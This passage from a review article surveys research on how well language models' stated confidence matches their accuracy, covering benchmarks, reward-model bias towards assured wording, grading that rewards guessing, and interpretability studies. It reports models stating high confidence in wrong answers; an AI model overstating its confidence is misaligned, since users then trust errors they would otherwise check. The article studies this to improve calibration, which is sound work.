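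The models were overconfident on the four sets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the two with the highest. But they underestimated their accuracy by more than twice as much on the reading questions as on the science questions, even though accuracy was about the same on both, so difficulty doesn't explain the size of the error.

The average for the logic puzzles isn't typical of any model, because the models fell into two groups. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, while the other seven solved 29% to 45%. Those seven still stated an average confidence of 78%, about 41 points too high, whereas o3's stated confidence was 15 points too low. A question that is hard for one model can be easy for another, so overconfidence measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another. The set is also small, because Michael and colleagues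 kept only the 86 puzzles for which every model gave a usable response.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Part of it may be a statistical artefact. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, a harder test lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so overconfidence grows even in someone with no motive to appear certain. The 100% ceiling on confidence adds to the effect, because a model that is right 97% of the time can overestimate its accuracy by at most 3 points but can underestimate it by far more.

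To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25, and asks how old he will be when he dies and how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age reached so far, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The correct confidence follows from official life tables. Let $q_i$ be the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

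$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$. If 60% of such people reach 80 and 6% of those die at 80, for example, that age contributes 3.6% to the sum.

As the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average stated confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. This difference is harder to attribute to noise in a model's knowledge of itself, because the margin is given in the question and one year is obviously a much harder target than 20.

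Some models' confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against question difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the chance of being right, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes as questions get harder. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. The mean slope was 0.73 for the six models they class as chat models and 0.17 for the five they class as reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.48 for the chat models and 0.94 for the reasoning models.

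The first reason to be careful with this large difference is that reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, used as an automatic judge, found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. A model that recalls the tables can calculate the right confidence, so good calibration here may not show that it can judge the limits of its own knowledge. When the study excluded every response with any sign of recall, only 36 questions remained for o3, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence for the advantage of reasoning models because it showed almost no strong signs of recall, and its slope was 0.18 both before and after the exclusions.

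The chat and reasoning labels are also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model here, although it solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while the two Claude Sonnet models count as reasoning models and solved fewer than half. On HaluEval, Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96%, but only 52% of the answers were right. Its calibration was worse than that of any chat model, while o3 was almost perfectly calibrated on the same answers.

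Models also round their numbers, as people do. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidences and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. Among the reasoning models, the share ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain errors of 10 or 20 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its confidences on LifeEval but had an ECE of only 0.04. Rounding mainly hurts discrimination, since a user can't rank twenty answers that all carry 95% confidence.

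### Questions chosen to defeat the models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Most call for a short exact answer, and models must state their confidence in each answer. When the test appeared in early 2025, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results for 55 models as of autumn 2026. The most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39%. The next two both answered about 46.5% correctly, but one had a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%.

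These errors are not ECEs. Scale Labs squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, which weights large gaps more heavily and gives a result at least as large as the ECE for the same bins. A useful yardstick is a model that always states 100%, whose error is simply 100% minus its accuracy. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives names and figures for some of the models in Scale's table of February 2026:

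| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two best models on Confidence Bench, was barely better calibrated here than a model that is certain of every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, but its error was still far larger than its ECE of 0.069 on Confidence Bench. The two errors are calculated with different formulas, which could explain some of the gap but hardly most of it.

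Calibration errors on the exam have fallen. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* table as of August 2025, the ten most accurate models had a median error of about 65%. By autumn 2026, the median was 47% for the nine of the top ten with a published error. But median accuracy in these groups also rose, from 18% to 44%, which would have cut the error of an always-certain model from 82% to 56%. The fall in calibration error is therefore no greater than one would expect from the rise in accuracy alone. At least one recent model is an exception. It had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%, so its average stated confidence can't have been above 66.5%.

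The way Humanity's Last Exam was assembled exaggerates overconfidence. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test made of only those 100 questions, it would show 90% confidence and get none right. The organisers did not use later models to select questions, but these models are likely to share some of the same misconceptions, so some of the effect remains. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because a confident, correct answer is then marked wrong. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an investigation by the research group FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain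 a revised version of the exam.

Even so, the exam results are a reason for caution. People often consult a model because a question is difficult, and high stated confidence is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on difficult questions than on ordinary ones.

### When the right answer is missing

Unlike the options in a medical exam question, a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not include the right answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

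The models still chose one of the remaining wrong options most of the time. GPT-4o chose the new option for 38% of the questions, Mistral-7B for 24% and GPT-5 for 19%. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. The share of all questions that GPT-5 answered wrongly with more than 80% confidence rose from 3% to 19%. For GPT-4o it rose from 18% to 43%, and for Mistral-7B, which was almost always close to 100% confident, from 50% to 76%. Although GPT-5 was the least likely of these three to indicate that it could not answer, its confidence gave the most warning of a mistake. Only 23% of its wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's.

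The study describes this as a test of missing clinical information, but it removed no facts about any patient. If a case clearly points to a disease that isn't listed, "insufficient information" doesn't accurately describe the problem, and a model might reasonably choose the nearest alternative. High confidence in that alternative is still a mistake. The failure might be larger or smaller with an option such as "none of the above".

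In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the options alone and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete or ambiguous. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But the questions were as complete as before, so the models had no good reason to become less confident. Accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-4o answered 78% of the questions correctly without a warning and 80% with the strongest one. The better evidence of overconfidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy without any warning. GPT-4o's confidence was 12.5 points above its accuracy and Mistral-7B's was 49 points above, while GPT-5's was 2 points below.

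### Two early findings that seem to conflict

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that post-trained models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, by Xiong and colleagues, studied many ways of prompting models for their confidence the same year. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary, it found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

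The two results are compatible, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, gives its answers an average token probability of 97%, and states 85% confidence in them. Its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy than the token probability is, but still 15 points too high.

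Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. In most cases stated confidence had the lower ECE, and token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated numbers. Yet GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% on the logic puzzles and solved 36% of them. The comparison is somewhat biased against token probabilities, because the models wrote out their reasoning first, which pushes the probability of the answer token towards 1.

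Stated confidence can be higher or lower than the average token probability. In the medical test with the correct option removed, GPT-4o stated 86% and had an average token probability of 88%, while Mistral-7B stated nearly 100% and had an average token probability of only 66%. The advantage that Tian and colleagues found is therefore worth checking for each model. Where token probabilities are available, comparing both measures on questions with known answers takes little work.

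### How people interpret a stated confidence

Good calibration helps only if readers understand the stated confidence and act on it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some participants also saw high or low confidence stated beside the answer, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or an assured or cautious phrase. The researchers chose these confidence levels themselves, so the experiment tests how people react to stated confidence, whether or not it is accurate.

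Participants rated answers marked as high confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even the low-confidence answers were rated above the middle of the scale. Whether the answer was actually correct affected ratings by about as much, so participants weren't good at spotting the errors themselves. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, though a wrong answer with high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot more than a right answer with low confidence. Participants rated only a single screenshot, and people who use the same system for months might learn how far to trust its stated confidence.

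The format mattered little, though percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the experiment and simple labels the highest. Most of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed beforehand had preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about medical advice, but asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources.

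People in the interviews disagreed about what the number means, which may be one reason it has so little effect. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, which is its meaning in calibration. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even with perfect calibration, 15 out of every 100 answers marked 85% are wrong, and someone who thinks the system has already checked them has no reason to look for the errors.

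## Where the stated number comes from

A stated confidence is text, so a model learns during training when to write "95%" and when to write "60%". Developers of open models often publish both the base model, which has had only pre-training, and the post-trained assistant. Comparing the two shows how much overconfidence post-training adds.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They gave both versions the same plain text prompt, then gave the post-trained version the question in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in chat format, so their results could not show whether the training or the format caused poor calibration.

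The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability confidence. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the ECE each model would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer in chat format.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, chat format | Error if always certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
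| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points on average, and the chat format added about 3 more. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format. Post-training added 32 points to the ECE of Gemma 3 4B but only 2 to that of Llama 3.1 70B. In chat format, both Gemma models were about as badly calibrated as a model that is certain of every answer.

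The paper describes these scores as covering all four options' probabilities, but the values are consistent with scoring only the chosen option. If Gemma 3 4B were always certain, scoring all four would give it an ECE of only 0.21, half the reported figure. The comparison between versions holds with either scoring method.

Post-training also worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which was already poor in the base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 after post-training and 0.61 in chat format. For P(True), a token-based measure that was fairly well calibrated before post-training, the averages were 0.10, 0.27 and 0.29. The base models' poor percentages are not surprising, since these models have had no training in rating answers on request. The chat format may add to the error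 partly because models give higher confidence to answers that appear as their own.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Post-training has several stages, and comparing the finished model with the base model doesn't separate their effects. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the last stage, in which a model learns from human preferences. They compared two small models that had already learned from example answers with versions that had also gone through preference training. The models answered common-sense questions, then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

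Preference training usually takes its reward from the score of a reward model, a second model that developers train on pairs of responses to predict which one people will prefer. Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. They made two copies of a response, added a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and had the reward models score both. The copy with the higher number consistently scored higher, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. When the researchers attached the low number to the better response and the high number to the worse one, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they had without the numbers.

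This bias explains how training could teach a model to state high numbers, but it can't be the direct cause in every case. In one of Leng and colleagues' training runs, none of the prompts asked for a confidence, yet the model's stated confidence had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC afterwards. The reward model probably gives higher scores to assured wording in general, so the model learns to sound sure and this carries over to the numbers. Training with a corrected reward model lowered the ECE, which supports the reward being at least partly responsible. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and developers' methods have changed since.

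### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

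Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the remaining 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, so its expected score is 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70, with about 30 wrong answers. A developer who selects models by their test scores will choose the one that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's expected score would fall to 40, below the other model's 60.

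More generally, let $p$ be the chance that a guess is right and $k$ the penalty for a wrong answer. A guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few added tests of honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

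Their argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it states 95% confidence in the answer. A test that grades only the answer gives the same score to a guess labelled 25% and a guess labelled 95%, so it does nothing to correct the stated number. The pressure to state a high number must come from somewhere else, such as a reward model that scores the whole response.

### When the model forms its confidence

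Training can explain why stated confidence is high on average, but it also varies between answers. To find out what it depends on, researchers examine a model's activations. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's activation draw on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The token's activation after the last layer determines the logits for the next token.

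Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or forms it while answering, stores it, and retrieves it later. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and finally "Confidence:". At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the instructions, so any confidence stored there must have formed before the request.

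They first used steering on Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations in a new run. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers is consistent with the model storing its confidence at the line break and retrieving it at the colon.

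Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a change at the line break affects the rating only by altering the model's representation of the answer. They took the line-break activation from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted it into one on which it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift up or down, so the activation carries information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

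The last experiments blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

- Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token.
- Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.
- Preventing the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

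The results show information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the stated number. This is probably not the only path, because each block left most ratings unchanged. In a longer prompt, blocking the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the main mechanism among several. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

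The stored confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was no better at predicting correctness than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

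### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. They had small open models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often each model was right. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict this accuracy before the model began its answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

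Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so moving an activation along the confidence direction would hardly change the accuracy that the first probe predicts. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has useful information about its own accuracy but does not use it when it states a number.

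The low similarity is weaker evidence than it might seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and many different sets of weights may predict accuracy equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for each signal, and found that the two groups were about as far apart as random ones. But when they found the directions by subtracting average activations instead of fitting probes, the similarity was 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. The two signals are clearly distinct, but how they relate depends on the method and the prompt.

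Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they chose the steering strength that would make the average stated confidence match the probe's prediction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. These are large improvements, but each result averages 50 ratings per question, and the probe needs training questions with known answers. Anyone who has such a probe could also report its prediction directly. The experiment matters mainly because it shows that the model contains information about its accuracy and that steering can bring the stated confidence closer to it.

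Steering directions taken from base models also worked on their post-trained versions. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88%, and strong steering brought this down to 11%. Post-training had evidently not removed the mechanism for stating low confidence. The test provides less evidence about whether the accuracy signal survives post-training, because the steering used only the direction for stated confidence.

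### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases, the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one.

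They used these cases to measure how much each component contributed to the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's activation separately. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's ten most influential components on PopQA, a set of factual questions, were also in the top ten on the two other question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

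Zhao and colleagues then tested two interventions on the top ten components. The first replaced each component's output with an average from runs in which the right answer had been substituted. The second steered the output part of the way towards that average. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence over each full question set, with the best steering strength for each.

| Model | Questions | Before | Output replaced | Best steering |
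| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Steering cut the error by 78% to 96% on PopQA, but only by 33% and 57% on MMLU. For the larger Qwen2.5 7B, the error on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Zhao and colleagues chose the best steering strength using the same questions they report results on. Platt scaling, which adjusts the number after the model has stated it, gave a lower error than steering in all four combinations they compared.

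A lower ECE also does not mean that the model got better at recognising its mistakes. Replacing the outputs in Llama gave an ECE of 0.018 on PopQA and a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the Brier score was probably worse with replacement because the confidences became more alike and therefore less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

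A further test suggests that these components respond more to the model's own choice than to the truth. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced this in turn with the correct "politician", with "political leader", with the wrong but plausible "priest", and with the nonsensical "board game". Across the selected questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by about the same amount. They had picked questions on which the right answer lowered confidence, so the drop after a correct answer means little by itself. But if the components were sensitive to correctness, a nonsensical answer should have had a different effect from a correct one.

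### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

If stated confidence depends on something other than correctness, it may be a better predictor of the model's behaviour than of its accuracy. In a separate paper, Kumaran tested this with an experiment modelled on studies of rats. In those studies, a rat chooses between two options and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts again. Researchers use how long the rat is willing to wait as a measure of its confidence.

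In the first phase of Kumaran's experiment, the model answers a question and then, in a separate step, states its confidence, either by choosing one of ten labelled levels or by giving a number from 0 to 100. The experimenter also records the model's confidence from its token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling. Nothing in this phase mentions a later decision. In the second phase, the model sees its answer and must either commit, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstain, which changes the response to "I don't know".

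Kumaran first ran this experiment on four models without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. The questions came from a four-option version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. The models answered 54% to 65% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 29% to 49% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Some models abstained on fewer than one question in ten and others on most. Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

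To compare the two relationships, Kumaran defines the decision-truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the probability that an answer the model later commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. The second is the usual AUROC for right and wrong answers. The gap is zero when confidence predicts the decision and correctness equally well, and positive when it predicts the decision better.

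| Measure of confidence | Range of the gap | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, labelled level | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, number | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The medians for labelled levels and token probability cover eight combinations of model and question set. The median for numbers leaves out one combination, in which Gemma 4 stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers. Token probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. When Kumaran removed a cautionary clause from the second prompt, the models abstained less often, but the pattern remained.

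The result extends to four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Token probability had a median gap of −0.03 in the seven combinations where it was available, but it is a poor comparison here because it no longer identified right answers consistently better than stated confidence did. One would expect this if a reasoning model settles its uncertainty before it writes the final answer.

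### Why the gap is not enough

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 50% for another 100, of which 50 are right. If it applies a threshold to its confidence, committing to every answer at 90% and abstaining from every answer at 50%, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 90% answers are wrong and some of the 50% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.74. The gap is 0.26, as large as any in Kumaran's table.

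Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence can predict and examined the residual. In the models without reasoning, token probability accounted for nearly all the information about correctness in stated confidence, so it could stand in for the model's evidence that an answer is right. The residual would predict nothing if stated confidence were only that evidence plus random noise, but it would predict the decision if stated confidence also contained a separate tendency to stand by the answer.

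The part of the labelled ratings that token probability could not predict still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When whatever stated confidence could predict was instead removed from token probability, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). A threshold applied to the evidence in the token probabilities cannot produce this pattern. Stated confidence must share something with the later decision that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

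Kumaran also found that a linear probe on Gemma 4's activation just after its answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, even though it had not yet seen the second prompt. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. The abstention probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so most of the signal appears only after the model answers. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that is perpendicular to the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

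### What the number might mean

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly reflecting the model's readiness to commit to its answer, while accepting that it carries some information about correctness. Zhao and colleagues' answer substitutions fit this view. If a rating reflects the model's readiness to stand by "architect", it should fall when any other answer replaces that word, including the correct one.

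However, a mistaken judgment of correctness could produce the same pattern. If a model wrongly treats a common misconception as true, it will state high confidence and commit to the answer. Both responses then share an error that does not predict correctness. Removing the evidence in the token probabilities would leave this error in the residual, where it would look like readiness to commit. Kumaran's analysis rules out noise that affects only the first report, but not an error that affects both responses. Kumaran acknowledges that an estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

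How to improve the stated number depends on what it represents. If it is a poor estimate of correctness, better access to the model's internal evidence should help, as in Miao and Ungar's steering experiment. If it mainly reflects readiness to commit, the model would have to be trained to use the number differently. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could tell the model about a penalty for wrong answers before it rates its confidence. The penalty does not change the probability that the answer is correct, so an estimate of correctness should stay the same, while readiness to commit should fall.

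## Why seeing its own answer makes a model more confident

If stated confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, showing the model that answer might raise its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with their latitude questions, but they measured confidence from token probabilities, so the result may not carry over to stated confidence, which they found to be a weaker guide to correctness.

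### The two-turn experiment

A language model remembers nothing of a conversation apart from the text it receives. Researchers can therefore record its answer and confidence, then ask the question again with the answer deleted, as if the model had never chosen. They could not do this with people. The experiment has four steps:

1. The first prompt contains one of the two-option latitude questions and requires a reply such as "My answer is:b". The researchers record the chosen letter and the probability of each letter.
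2. The second prompt repeats the question and the model's reply. In half of the conditions, the reply shows the model's actual answer. In the other half, the researchers replace the letter with "xx" and tell the model that they have done so.
3. The same prompt describes the fictitious adviser as trained on the same data, with an accuracy of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or has its own answer masked by "xx".
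4. The model gives its final answer, and the researchers record the probabilities again.

Gemma 3 12B answered all 2,000 questions once in each of the 36 conditions. Kumaran and colleagues divided its logits by 3.3 to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. They tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switched.

The conditions with masked advice isolate the effect of the visible answer, because they add no evidence about the city.

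### How much the visible answer matters

Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid the first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it. Most of the difference comes from trials with contrary advice. When they masked the advice, Gemma changed roughly 12% of its hidden answers (a figure implied by the averages) and none of its visible ones, in 12,000 trials of each kind. The changes to hidden answers reflect random sampling and the model's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

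Gemma's average confidence in its first choice also rose by 0.21 when the model could see its answer. When both the answer and the advice were masked, average confidence stayed within 0.001 of its initial level.

A rise of this size is enough to eliminate nearly all changes of mind. Suppose Gemma's confidence in "b" is 0.75. That figure is calculated from logits divided by 3.3, but the model samples its answers from the original logits, which give "a" a 2.6% probability. If seeing "b" raises the confidence to 0.96, the probability of "a" falls to about one in 36,000.

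Three other models showed the bias too. The first column below covers all types of advice, and the other two cover only trials with masked advice.

| Model | Fewer changes of mind when the answer is visible | Change in confidence, answer hidden | Change in confidence, answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | −0.08 | +0.14 |
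| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not measured | not measured |

These are the figures of the July 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

GPT-4o became less confident when it was asked the same question again without seeing its first answer. Showing the answer prevented this loss and raised confidence above the initial level. With masked advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden but only 0.7% when they were visible. Seeing the answer made little difference when the advice was contrary, as GPT-4o switched 88% of the time with the answer hidden and 84% with it visible.

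The reasoning model o1-preview changed its answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible. OpenAI did not give access to the model's logits, so the researchers could not measure its confidence, and they tested it on only 150 questions per condition because of the cost. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47%) than when the adviser disagreed (34%). It evidently could not use the advice, and the researchers did not analyse it further.

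Kumaran and colleagues also found the bias when they gave Gemma 3 12B four-option factual questions instead of questions about latitudes. They fitted a statistical model that predicted Gemma's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice, and whether its answer was visible. In the fitted model, showing the answer multiplied the odds of the first choice by about four, which would raise a confidence of 50% to 80%. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behaviour closely on multiple-choice arithmetic problems.

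### Three controls

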